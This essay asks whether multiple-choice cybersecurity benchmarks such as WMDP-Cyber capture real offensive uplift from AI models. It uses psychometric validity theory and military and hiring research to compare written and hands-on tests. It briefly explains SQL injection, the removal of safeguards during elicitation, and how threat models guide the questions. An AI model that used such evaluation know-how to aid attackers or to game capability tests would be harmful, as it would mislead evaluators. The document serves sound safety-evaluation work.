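# Do multiple-choice cyber knowledge scores measure real offensive uplift?

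## What is being measured, and how a score becomes a claim

AI developers and several government institutes test large AI models for their ability to help people carry out cyberattacks. The results usually appear in a system card or model card, which the developer publishes with a new model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers cybersecurity as one of three areas where a model's abilities could be used for good or harm, along with harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some tests are multiple-choice quizzes, some are puzzles that a model tries to solve with real hacking tools, and a few involve human participants.

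Suppose a model answers about 90% of a set of security questions correctly. A reader from outside the field would like to know whether the model helps people who attack computer systems. Inferring that from the score takes several steps, each resting on assumptions that may not hold. For about seventy years, psychologists and educational testers have studied how to check such steps, mostly for tests of schoolchildren, job applicants and trainee doctors, and much of their work applies here.

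### Four kinds of test

A knowledge test such as WMDP-Cyber is a set of multiple-choice questions about security, and the score is the share that the model answers correctly. The model needs no tools and marking is automatic, so a run is quick and cheap.

A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle. The solver receives a program, file or website with a deliberate weakness and has to exploit it to recover a hidden string called a flag. Marking is still automatic, since the flag is either right or wrong, but the model now has to run commands and respond to their output.

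A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where a person or a model can attempt a multi-step attack, such as breaking into one computer, finding a password there, and using it to reach the next. Evaluators count the steps the attacker completes or record whether it completes all of them.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign human participants to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. The other three formats usually involve no human attacker.

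Test formats can vary between developers, and between subjects for the same developer. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which covers a later model in the Grok series, lists two tests under cyber, CyberGym and HackerBench, and a set of multiple-choice questions under biology and chemistry.

### Uplift and autonomous capability

"Better off" needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance, speed or scale of success at an attack when AI joins the tools they would otherwise have. For the chance of success it is a subtraction:

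uplift = P(success | person with AI) − P(success | person with ordinary tools)

P(success | person with AI) is the probability that a person succeeds, given that they have the AI. Suppose 200 people with some programming experience each get one day to break into a practice server. Half have a search engine and the usual free software, and 12 of those 100 succeed. The other half also have an AI model, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance alone can change the result considerably, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 29 points.

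One could also report the ratio, which in this example is 2.5. The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 4% is fourfold but only three percentage points, while a rise from 70% to 88% is again 18 points but a ratio of less than 1.3. The same subtraction can measure uplift in speed or scale, using hours or numbers of targets instead of probabilities. A skilled attacker who would have succeeded anyway may be no more likely to succeed but may finish in two hours instead of ten.

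The second term of the subtraction, what people could already do, is easy to forget, and it changes over time. A model adds little by supplying a fact that is on the first page of any web search. Once capable models are free to download, they also count as ordinary tools, and a new model's uplift is what it adds beyond them. Uplift also depends on the person, because beginners and professionals start with different abilities and get stuck on different things.

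A knowledge score estimates P(correct answer | model alone), with no person involved and no comparison with other tools.

Autonomous capability is a separate quantity. It is what a model can do with tools and a goal but no human steering it, and a model can provide uplift without it. Suppose a model loses track of its task after a dozen steps and has never completed an intrusion alone. A beginner trying to follow a published attack hits an error message, pastes it into the chat, learns that one piece of software is the wrong version, and continues. The model has raised the beginner's chance of success, even though its own success rate on whole attacks is zero.

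A model can also show impressive autonomy but provide almost no uplift. Suppose it can break into a server unaided by exploiting a ten-year-old flaw that a free program can already exploit, just as fast, at the press of a button. If everyone in the comparison group has that program, nearly everyone succeeds with or without the AI, and the uplift is close to zero.

Still, high autonomous capability is evidence of uplift when a person can access the model, pay for the computing and avoid a refusal. If the model can carry out an attack that no existing tool can, that person gains a great deal just by asking for it.

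### What a construct is

Both uplift and autonomous capability are what psychologists call constructs. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, and the classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They describe a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Their examples were traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of the construct.

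Cronbach and Meehl distinguished four ways to study whether a test is valid. In a predictive study, the tester gives the test and later correlates the scores with a criterion, meaning the outcome the tester cares about. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks may still use a block test if its scores predict good work. In a concurrent study, the tester collects both measures at about the same time, usually to find out whether one can replace the other. Their example is substituting a multiple-choice spelling test for dictation, which is much like substituting a security quiz for hacking. A content study defines a universe of tasks and checks that the test items are a fair sample of it. Construct validation is for cases where no criterion or universe of tasks is good enough to judge the test against.

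Cyberattacks come close to that situation. The criterion would be success in real attacks, but testers cannot run real attacks on strangers, many victims never report what happened, and attackers rarely disclose which tools they used. Some criterion evidence is available, but nobody has a reliable set of outcomes to compare with the scores.

When there is no accepted measure to check a test against, Cronbach and Meehl proposed making predictions about the construct and seeing how many come true. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two measures move together.) That alone does not make it a test of anxiety, since students with high academic ambitions might sweat too. If the test also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the person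 is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, then anxiety becomes a more plausible explanation and ambition a less plausible one. They called the whole web of expected relations a nomological network. For a test of attacking skill, it would include predictions such as that professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, outscore ordinary web developers, and that models with higher scores get further into a simulated computer network. If such predictions keep failing, we have to stop interpreting the score as a measure of attacking skill.

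One of their checks suits language models particularly well. It borrows a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen about coaching pupils for a test. If the coaching also improves the pupils' schoolwork, the rise in scores is evidence that the test is a good measure of intellectual ability, but if only the scores go up, the test is a poor one. A developer who trains a model on thousands of practice questions about security is coaching it in the same way. If the model's quiz score then rises by twenty points but it solves no more hacking puzzles than before, the gain reflects something other than attacking skill.

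Cronbach and Meehl wanted validity stated as a degree, not as a verdict of valid or invalid, and illustrated this with a small calculation. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that call for some creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60² = 36% of that variation does reflect creativity. The true share would lie somewhere between 36% and 84%, a wide but reasonable range for two studies.

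### Two ways for a score to mislead

Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined the various kinds of validity into one. Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to a score and the actions they take on it, not of the test itself. So the same 90% on the same security quiz might support the claim "this model has read widely about security" but not the claim "this model makes criminals more effective". Cronbach and Meehl had defined constructs as attributes of people, but Messick allowed scores to describe groups, situations, objects and institutions too, so the theory can in principle be applied to software.

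One of the two threats that Messick says are present in every assessment is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the ability. A quiz about attacks doesn't test most of what carrying one out involves: noticing a weakness that nobody has pointed out, recovering when the first attempt fails, staying undetected, and keeping a plan together over days. If the construct is uplift, the quiz also leaves out the person the model is supposed to help.

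Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability being tested raises or lowers the score. Messick used the term irrelevant easiness for cases where a question's format contains clues to the answer, or where the material happens to be familiar, as when a musician's sight-reading exam uses a piece the musician has practised for years. Language models learn from vast amounts of internet text, which may include any published quiz. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when hard prose in a science exam reduces the marks of poor readers. A model may know an answer but lose the mark because it refuses to discuss attacks or replies in a form that the marking program cannot read. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and removal of safeguards that bring out a model's full ability.

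As Messick acknowledged, what counts as irrelevant is often disputed. Skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but essential to a test of something broader. In cyber evaluations, explaining patiently has little to do with autonomous capability, but it may be much of what a beginner gains from a model. Similarly, refusals interfere with measuring the most harm a model could do, but they are part of measuring what attackers gain from the product as sold.

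Realistic tests have these problems too. Messick thought irrelevant clues were a particular problem in "authentic" simulations of real tasks, because a rich context contains hints that make its complexity manageable. One such hint in a capture-the-flag task is that the solver knows a weakness exists and somebody has put a flag behind it, whereas a real attacker can spend weeks on a system with no way in.

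### Agreement between different methods

If format can affect a score, a second test in the same format only weakly confirms the first. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into a procedure. They argued that every test combines some content with some method, and that both affect people's scores. Agreement between two very similar measures of the same trait is reliability, while validity requires agreement between measures that are as different as possible, which they called convergent evidence. They also asked for discriminant evidence that a test does not correlate too strongly with tests of things it is supposed to differ from.

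Separating content from method requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. In Campbell and Fiske's made-up data, the same trait measured by two methods correlates 0.57, and two traits measured by the same method correlate 0.51. Two traits measured by different methods correlate only 0.22. The gap between 0.51 and 0.22 comes from the shared method.

Real tests often did worse. Campbell and Fiske re-examined psychologist Robert L. Thorndike's 1936 study of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three parts of the test, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another. Each correlated at least as strongly with the part of a general mental-alertness test that used a similar kind of task, at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. The data showed no sign of a separate social intelligence, and the test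 mostly measured ordinary verbal and mental ability.

A security quiz could fail in the same way. Here the two subjects could be security and biology, and the two methods quizzes and hands-on tasks. If models' security quiz scores follow their biology quiz scores more closely than they follow their results on hands-on security tasks, the quiz largely measures general knowledge or skill at quizzes. Convergent evidence is easy to find with language models because almost every score rises from one generation to the next, so nearly any two tests will correlate in a sample that mixes old and new models. Discriminant evidence is harder to get. A high correlation between a knowledge test and a hacking test is much stronger evidence that they share something specific to security if it also holds among models of similar general ability.

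### A chain of four inferences

Messick's theory is comprehensive, but it does not tell a tester where to start. Michael Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) is more practical. It treats the interpretation of a score as an argument that leads from the score to a statement or an action, and the interpretation is valid to the extent that the argument is plausible. The tester should therefore write out the argument, identify its assumptions, and look for evidence on the most doubtful ones. Kane worried that testers without such a plan would collect whatever evidence was easiest to get.

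The full argument has four links. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains them clearly for teachers of medicine, who face a similar problem when they watch a student operate on a simulator and have to judge how the student will do with a patient.

| Link | What one has to assume | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark for an answer captures what the test-taker did | Checks on wording, answer options and marking |
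| Generalisation | The total reflects performance on all tasks of that kind | A plan for sampling tasks, enough of them, consistent results |
| Extrapolation | Performance in the test reflects performance in the world | A realistic setting, correlation with real-life measures, comparisons of experts and novices |
| Decision | The performance is a sound reason for acting | The good and bad consequences of acting on the score |

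We can follow one invented question, of the kind an introductory security course might set, through all four. A tester types a quotation mark into the username box of a login page, and the page returns a database error. Which weakness does this suggest? The options are SQL injection, weak password storage, an expired certificate and an open network port. The right answer is SQL injection, a flaw in which a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, which lets the visitor add their own commands. The model picks it and gets a mark.

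The scoring link is the inference from the mark to the claim that the model knew the answer, and it can fail in several ways. A blind guess succeeds one time in four. This question is also badly written, because it contains the word "database" and SQL is the name of a database language, so a test-taker who knows nothing about security could match the two. Elsewhere in the set, the answer key may be wrong or the marking program may misread a reply. Guessing, at least, is easy to correct for. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 90% then corresponds to a k of about 87%, while a score of 40% corresponds to a k of only 20%, so guessing matters little near the top of the scale and more lower down.

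Generalisation takes us from these questions to all the questions we might have asked. One source of uncertainty in this step is sampling error. The standard error of a score p on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 90% on 100 questions it is 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%, and a rival model that scores 93% may be no better. With 2,000 questions, the interval shrinks to a little over one point either side. Adding questions doesn't correct an unbalanced pool, though. If most of the 2,000 questions test textbook definitions, the score is mainly a precise measure of how well the model knows textbook definitions. Adding questions also doesn't help if the model has seen them before. A simple check for this would be to reword the login question or replace the quotation mark with a less well-known symptom.

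Extrapolation is the step from performance on test tasks to performance outside the test. For autonomous capability, this means claiming that a model that recognises SQL injection in a quiz can also find and exploit it on a live website. But the quiz question included the revealing symptom and four explanations, one of which was guaranteed to be correct. On a live site, the model would have to type the quotation mark itself to produce the symptom. The error may be hidden, a filter may block the obvious commands, and an alarm may go off. Even a successful injection only gets the model into the database, which may contain nothing valuable.

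Inferring uplift from a correct answer requires even more steps. The model has to know the fact, the person has to ask for it, the model has to give it in a usable form, the person has to act on it correctly, and the result has to be better than it would have been with a web search. SQL injection is in every introductory textbook, so a correct answer to this question is compatible with nearly zero uplift, whatever it implies about the model's knowledge.

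The last link leads from a belief about the world to a decision, such as holding back a model or adding safeguards. Kane pointed out that actions need their own assumptions, including how much the possible outcomes matter relative to each other. A developer might accept that a model helps beginners break into poorly kept websites and still release it, because the same model helps the owners fix those websites or because equally good models are already free. Somebody who gives those reasons less weight could accept the same facts and decide the other way. Cook and Hatala give the medical example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often does not help. The test remains useful for checking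 whether a known cancer has come back after treatment.

Strong evidence for one link does not support the others. Cook and Hatala make this point about reliability, since no amount of it shows whether a test's content is right. Kane illustrates the problem with an old joke about an airline pilot who announces that the compass and radio are gone and the plane is lost, but that it is making excellent time thanks to a tail wind. A knowledge score with a tiny margin of error but no evidence on extrapolation has much the same problem. Extrapolation is clearly the first link to worry about for a security quiz, especially when the claim concerns uplift.

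### How often test builders supply the evidence

This checking still matters because the people who build tests for language models don't routinely do it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Measuring what Matters* with 29 expert reviewers. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for work on language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and ended up with 445 to read closely.

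Of these articles, 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether a lead of two or three points is more than luck. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query for a plain-language request, while 28.5% used only tasks constructed for testing. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. On extrapolation, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting and 32.4% with human performance.

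The 53.4% is probably too high, because Bean and colleagues counted articles that offered any kind of evidence, and in some the evidence was little more than a suggestion that the article's own design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also less precise than their decimal places imply. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low share of real-world tasks is not always a fault. Security testers will always have to construct tasks, because an attack on a working hospital cannot be a test item, but they could fairly easily add a comparison with a more realistic setting.

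In one of the review's examples, a benchmark borrows problems from a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Good results on it do not predict performance with larger numbers, which language models struggle with, and no one would spot this failure to generalise from the score. In another example, models did significantly worse on new questions of the same type as those in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, than on the originals. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign that the originals were in the training data.

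The review covers papers only through 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review. This gap matters for cybersecurity, where developers run their own tests and report them in system cards. There is no strong reason to expect better practices in those tests, but the review cannot settle the question.

Tests can also become saturated as they age, meaning that they separate the best models poorly or not at all. This often happens because the models all score near the maximum, but scores can also bunch together lower down. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. The survey adds that a saturated benchmark can still be valid. However, a small difference in scores becomes weaker evidence of a meaningful difference in ability, because the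 wording of a prompt, or a few questions leaked into training data, can move a score by as much as the gap between two leading models.

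## What research on human skills says about written and hands-on tests

Medical schools, armed forces and employers often have to judge what people can do from written exams. Some have given the same people a written test and a hands-on test and compared the scores. These comparisons measure, at least for humans, how well written scores predict hands-on performance, the inference that looks so doubtful for a security quiz.

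### Miller's pyramid

Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, sorted the assessment of doctors into four levels, which medical teachers draw as a pyramid. The bottom level, "knows", means recalling facts about a disease. Above it, "knows how" means applying those facts to a case described on paper, "shows how" means treating an actor who plays the patient while an examiner watches, and "does" means treating real patients on an ordinary working day. *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) reports that Miller thought no single method could assess anything as complicated as medical practice, and that each level needed its own methods.

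The medical examples in the table come from Memorial University's *Summative Assessment Procedure for Phase 4 Courses*, a set of rules for medical students. The last column adds the closest cyber format.

| Level | Typical medical assessment | Closest cyber format |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Multiple-choice questions, oral exam | Knowledge test |
| Knows how | Harder multiple-choice questions that require applying knowledge, oral exam | Knowledge test with questions about scenarios |
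| Shows how | Staged clinical exam, simulation lab | Capture-the-flag task, cyber range |
| Does | Records of procedures and encounters with patients | None (reports of real attacks come closest) |

Cyber evaluations fit the pyramid poorly in several places. The pyramid doesn't account for length or realism, so capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges share a level, even though a capture-the-flag task may take ten minutes and a range may require dozens of connected steps. Uplift trials have no natural place on it because they are a way of comparing groups, and the task inside one could be a quiz, a puzzle or a whole simulated network. The pyramid also describes a single test-taker, whereas uplift concerns a person and a model working together.

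The top level of Miller's scheme, performance in the workplace, is hard to assess even in medicine. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) notes that when Miller proposed the scheme, he stressed new simulation techniques for "shows how", while workplace assessment remained largely unexplored. Assessing attackers at this level is harder still because, unlike doctors in a hospital, they don't let observers watch them work.

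St Emlyn's *Assessment framework*, a guide for medical teachers, warns against reading the pyramid as a ranking in which higher tests are better, and instead considers what claim each assessment can support. If a developer wants to know whether a model can explain a published software flaw to a beginner, questions at the "knows how" level may be more informative than a puzzle that the model solves without explaining anything.

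### The same soldiers, tested twice

The pyramid doesn't show how closely performance at one level tracks performance at another. The largest attempt to measure this, the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement project, followed an error in scaling the scores of the US military's entrance test. Because of the error, closer to 50% than 20% of the people who enlisted between 1976 and 1980 came from a low-scoring category, between the 10th and 30th percentiles. Congress began to doubt the test. The services had always defended it by showing that it predicted success in training school, but training schools mostly graded people with more written tests. The project set out to compare entrance test scores with how well people did the job.

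The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes the project. The services built hands-on tests for 28 jobs. Each test had about 15 tasks and took four to eight hours. A trained observer watched each person do a real task, or a close replica, and marked every step pass or fail. Navy machinist's mates took their test in a ship's engine room, where one task was to respond to a loss of pressure in the main engine's oil pump. When the observer couldn't see a step, such as reading a gauge, the sailor touched the gauge and said what it showed.

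For each job, the Army used panels of experts to narrow about 800 tasks down to 30. The multiple-choice test covered all 30, and the hands-on test covered 15 of them. The written questions tended to ask about the perceptions, decisions and actions that a task required. The Army gave the full set of tests to 5,200 soldiers in nine jobs, and the Marine Corps tested over 2,500 people in five infantry jobs. By September 1989 the services and the Pentagon had spent almost $28 million.

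The National Research Council lists the correlation between written and hands-on scores for 16 groups of soldiers, marines and sailors. It ranges from 0.35 for Army vehicle and generator mechanics to 0.61 for Marine machine-gunners, and the average is about 0.47. Squaring that gives 22% as the share of variation that the two tests have in common. For the nine Army jobs, three other correlations help to interpret the result:

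| Army job | Job-knowledge test with hands-on test | Performance ratings with hands-on test | School-knowledge test with hands-on test | School-knowledge test with job-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Cannon crewman | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Tank crewman | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Radio teletype operator | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
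| Motor transport operator | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Administrative specialist | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Medical specialist | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Military police | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The written job test did better than one might expect. In every job, it tracked hands-on performance more closely than ratings of job performance did. The last two columns are less favorable to written tests. In every job, the school-knowledge test, which covered what soldiers learn in training, agreed more with the other written test than with the hands-on test. Shared content may explain some of that agreement, but Campbell and Fiske's work on shared methods would also predict this pattern.

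The National Research Council used a hypothetical group of 400 workers, whose test scores correlate 0.40 with their job performance, to illustrate how much error a correlation of this size leaves. Of the 100 workers with low test scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. But 13 of the low scorers perform above average or better, and 55 of the high scorers don't reach that level. Such a test is useful for choosing among many applicants but unreliable for judging one person, and a developer about to release a new model needs to judge that one model.

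A single correlation can also hide large differences between parts of a job. Among Marine riflemen, a general aptitude score from the entrance test correlated 0.51 with performance in land navigation but only 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades. A cyberattack involves different kinds of work too, so how well a quiz predicts performance on a hacking test will depend on which steps earn points.

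Even the hands-on tests measured only what people could do. The project deliberately set aside what they would do, which depends on motivation, much as AI evaluators set refusals aside during elicitation. The tests allowed reference material where the job did. Jet engine mechanics must work from a manual, so part of their test was finding the right manual and procedure. A closed-book quiz rewards memory, which matters less to an attacker with a search engine.

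The National Research Council concluded that written and hands-on tests were not interchangeable, although their correlation was fairly strong compared with those of other variables. It said a written test might still be an adequate substitute if it led to the same selection and placement decisions. A developer could apply this standard to a security quiz by asking whether a hands-on test would ever have led to different safeguards.

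### Noisy tests and narrow samples

Some of the gap between the two kinds of test comes from noise. A test's reliability is the consistency of its scores, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. When two tests are imperfectly reliable, the correlation between them is lower than the correlation between the abilities behind them, an effect known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

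For machinist's mates in the engine room, written and hands-on scores had an observed correlation of 0.43. The National Research Council estimated the reliability of the hands-on test at 0.72 and assumed 0.85 for the written one. Correcting for this measurement error raises the correlation to 0.55 (0.43 / √(0.72 × 0.85)). Measurement error therefore explains part of why the correlation is below 1, but even without it the two tests would share only about 30% of their variation.

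The psychologist John Hunter argued that knowing how to do something is much the same as being able to do it. He reported correlations as high as 0.80 between job knowledge and hands-on performance after statistical corrections. The National Research Council was wary of these figures because the corrections were large and relied on strong assumptions.

Hands-on tests can be especially noisy. When Marine riflemen retook one, the reliability of single tasks ranged from 0.17 to 0.73. Suppose a security quiz has a reliability of 0.95, a set of a dozen hacking puzzles has a reliability of 0.50, and the underlying abilities correlate 0.70. The observed correlation would be 0.70 × √(0.95 × 0.50) = 0.48. An evaluator who saw that number might underestimate how much knowledge matters, because a dozen puzzles are too few to measure hacking skill reliably.

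Correlations also shrink when the test-takers are too similar, which statisticians call range restriction. Let r be the correlation in the full population and u the ratio of the restricted to the full standard deviation, a measure of spread, on the test used for selection. Then:

restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose quiz scores and hands-on scores correlate 0.70 across all language models, weak and strong. An evaluator looks only at the best models, whose quiz scores have 30% of the full spread. With r = 0.70 and u = 0.30, the correlation among these models is 0.21/√0.554, or about 0.28. The scores can therefore correlate weakly among leading models even if they correlate strongly across all models.

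The effect also works in reverse. Suppose the correlation is 0.40 in an ordinary sample. If an analyst picks models that are twice as spread out, u is 2 and the formula gives 0.66. Comparing a few very old models with a few very new ones can therefore make a quiz look like an excellent predictor of hacking skill, even if it barely separates this year's models.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, which is unlikely to hold near the maximum score. It also requires a realistic value of u. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that psychologists had routinely overcorrected. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores on that test falls to 60% of what it was among all applicants. If the employer hires on something else that correlates 0.50 or less with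 the test, the spread usually stays above 90%. Researchers had applied corrections meant for the first situation to studies of the second, which made many hiring tests look better than they were. Evaluators of AI can avoid this mistake by calculating the spread directly from the models' scores.

### Predicting performance at work

Most research on hiring compares test scores with performance on the job, usually as rated by a supervisor. Psychologists call the correlation between the two the test's validity, a narrower use of the word than Messick's. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, combined decades of such studies. They reported a validity of 0.54 for work samples, which are hands-on tests using standardised versions of real job tasks, slightly higher than the 0.48 for job-knowledge tests.

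The lead did not last once *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) found serious faults in an influential early review of work samples. The review had counted some written knowledge tests as work samples. Some of its studies had kept only the top and bottom thirds of workers, which inflates correlations in the way just described. In others, the people who rated job performance already knew the test scores or had given the test themselves. Six results with this last fault, which the paper analysed separately, had an average correlation of 0.69. Studies without these faults averaged 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for noise in the measures of job performance.

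Sackett and colleagues adopted that 0.33 for work samples. For job-knowledge tests, they used 59 studies in which the test matched the job, with an average observed correlation of 0.31. Assuming a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings, they corrected this to 0.31 / √0.60 = 0.40. Both estimates were lower than earlier ones, and the estimate for written tests was higher than the one for work samples.

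The two figures come from different studies of different jobs, and results vary a good deal within each set, so they are not enough to conclude that quizzes measure skill better than hands-on tests do. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up article by Sackett and colleagues, gives a lower bound for each kind of test that about 90% of settings should exceed. The bounds are nearly the same, at 0.23 for knowledge tests and 0.21 for work samples.

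Supervisors' ratings are also a questionable standard. In the Army data they correlated no more than 0.28 with hands-on scores, perhaps because supervisors also reward effort, leadership and discipline. But flawed ratings can't be the whole explanation, because Roth and colleagues found almost the same observed correlation for work samples when the studies used objective measures of performance. For cyberattacks, where success doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion, the military project is probably the better guide, since it compared written tests with performance on the task itself.

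Work samples still have a logical advantage. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) points out that inferring job performance from a work sample takes a smaller leap than inferring it from a paper test. But it also notes that work samples may partly identify people who have done the task before, who are not necessarily the most talented.

### Evidence from security jobs

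The evidence specific to cybersecurity is thin, and much of it uses course grades as the outcome. *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test for Military Enlisted Technical Training* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014) describes a test for choosing US military trainees. The researchers interviewed 72 military specialists to decide what the test should cover, but it had to fit into about 20 minutes on an existing computer system, which practically ruled out anything except questions with fixed answer options. Scores had a correlation of 0.64 with final grades in technical training, according to a summary in *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022). The military's general test of verbal and mathematical ability had a higher correlation, 0.73. A correlation with grades also has the weakness that led the services to start their hands-on project.

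*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* reports on a Swedish test for conscripts that combines multiple-choice questions about computers with reasoning questions. Of the 62 candidates who took it, 27 later finished the training. After an adjustment for range restriction, a general ability test explained 20% of the variation in their course scores, and adding the cyber test raised this to 34%. The result is encouraging, but the sample of 27 is very small, and the total score doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning.

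The same article summarises a 2019 study by Dreibelbis that used superiors' ratings of 139 cybersecurity workers. Problem-solving ability correlated 0.29 with the ratings and conscientiousness 0.30, but technical knowledge had no statistically significant correlation. With 139 people, a correlation below about 0.17 isn't significant, so a modest link could still exist. Everyone in the study already had a security job, which probably narrowed the range of knowledge.

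Most of the available figures on professional certificates are opinions. ISC2 (2026), which sells certificates, surveyed 1,533 certificate holders, many of whom reported that certification had improved their job performance. An article from NIST, the US standards agency, cites a less favourable survey by the training company Immersive Labs, in which 32% of more than 570 security leaders and executives called certificates effective at mitigating cyber threats. Both organisations have a commercial interest in the answer, and opinions are no substitute for comparing the work of certificate holders with that of similar people without certificates. Another NIST paper, which describes itself as exploratory, treats certificates that measure the ability to perform security tasks as a goal not yet reached.

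Hacking competitions and certificates with a practical exam resemble work samples, so a correlation of around 0.3 with job ratings is a reasonable first guess for them, but only a guess. Competitions also reward speed, while much security work is slow.

### From people to language models

The formulas for noise and range apply to any set of scores, whoever or whatever produced them, but the correlation of 0.47 between written and hands-on tests partly reflects how people learn. A mechanic who repairs engines for two years learns facts about engines while getting better at repairing them. Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, examined these links in four studies with 1,474 people in total. They used path analysis, which starts with an assumed diagram of causes and uses the correlations to estimate the strength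 of each arrow.

Practice alone could produce a correlation between knowledge and skill close to the military average. Suppose practice correlates 0.70 with knowledge and 0.70 with skill, and nothing else connects knowledge and skill. They will then correlate 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, although neither affects the other. If everyone had the same amount of practice, the correlation would be zero. In real life, some correlation would remain, because knowledge also helps people perform and able people gain both knowledge and skill faster.

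People's knowledge of a job can also differ from their skill at it. *The Role of Early Supervisory Experience in Supervisor Performance* fitted a similar model to data on 570 soldiers in their second tour of duty. Supervisory experience had a greater effect on the soldiers' proficiency at supervising than on their knowledge of it, while general ability had a greater effect on their knowledge.

A person who scores 90% on a hard security quiz has probably spent a lot of time at a keyboard. The same score from a language model may only show that it was trained on a lot of text, since a model can learn from thousands of written accounts of break-ins without ever running a command and seeing it fail. The correlation between written and hands-on scores could therefore be weaker in models than in people, but it could also be stronger, because almost all scores rise together from one generation of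 models to the next.

Developers now also train models on agentic tasks, in which the model runs commands, receives the results and is rewarded for success. This weakens the argument above, because such training is much closer to practice and may build knowledge and skill together, as work does in people. How far it does so depends on the tasks. Training on puzzles with hidden flags might mostly improve a model's ability to solve such puzzles. And if a model could already answer nearly all the quiz questions after training on text, practice could greatly improve its hacking without changing its quiz score. Two models with the same quiz score might then differ widely in what they can do, and an evaluator would find this out only by giving both a hands-on test.

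## How multiple-choice security tests work and what they capture

WMDP-Cyber is the cybersecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled it with academics and consultants for more than $200,000. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) write in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it was needed because developers' own tests for dangerous abilities were private and covered only a few scenarios, so outside researchers couldn't use them to work on reducing the danger.

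### Questions close to the dangerous ones

The writers began with threat models, descriptions of how an attacker might use AI at each stage of an attack. They then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public list of questions about the most dangerous techniques could help attackers, so the writers aimed to test knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload that does the damage, a trigger and a way to infect machines, and a question can cover just one of these parts.

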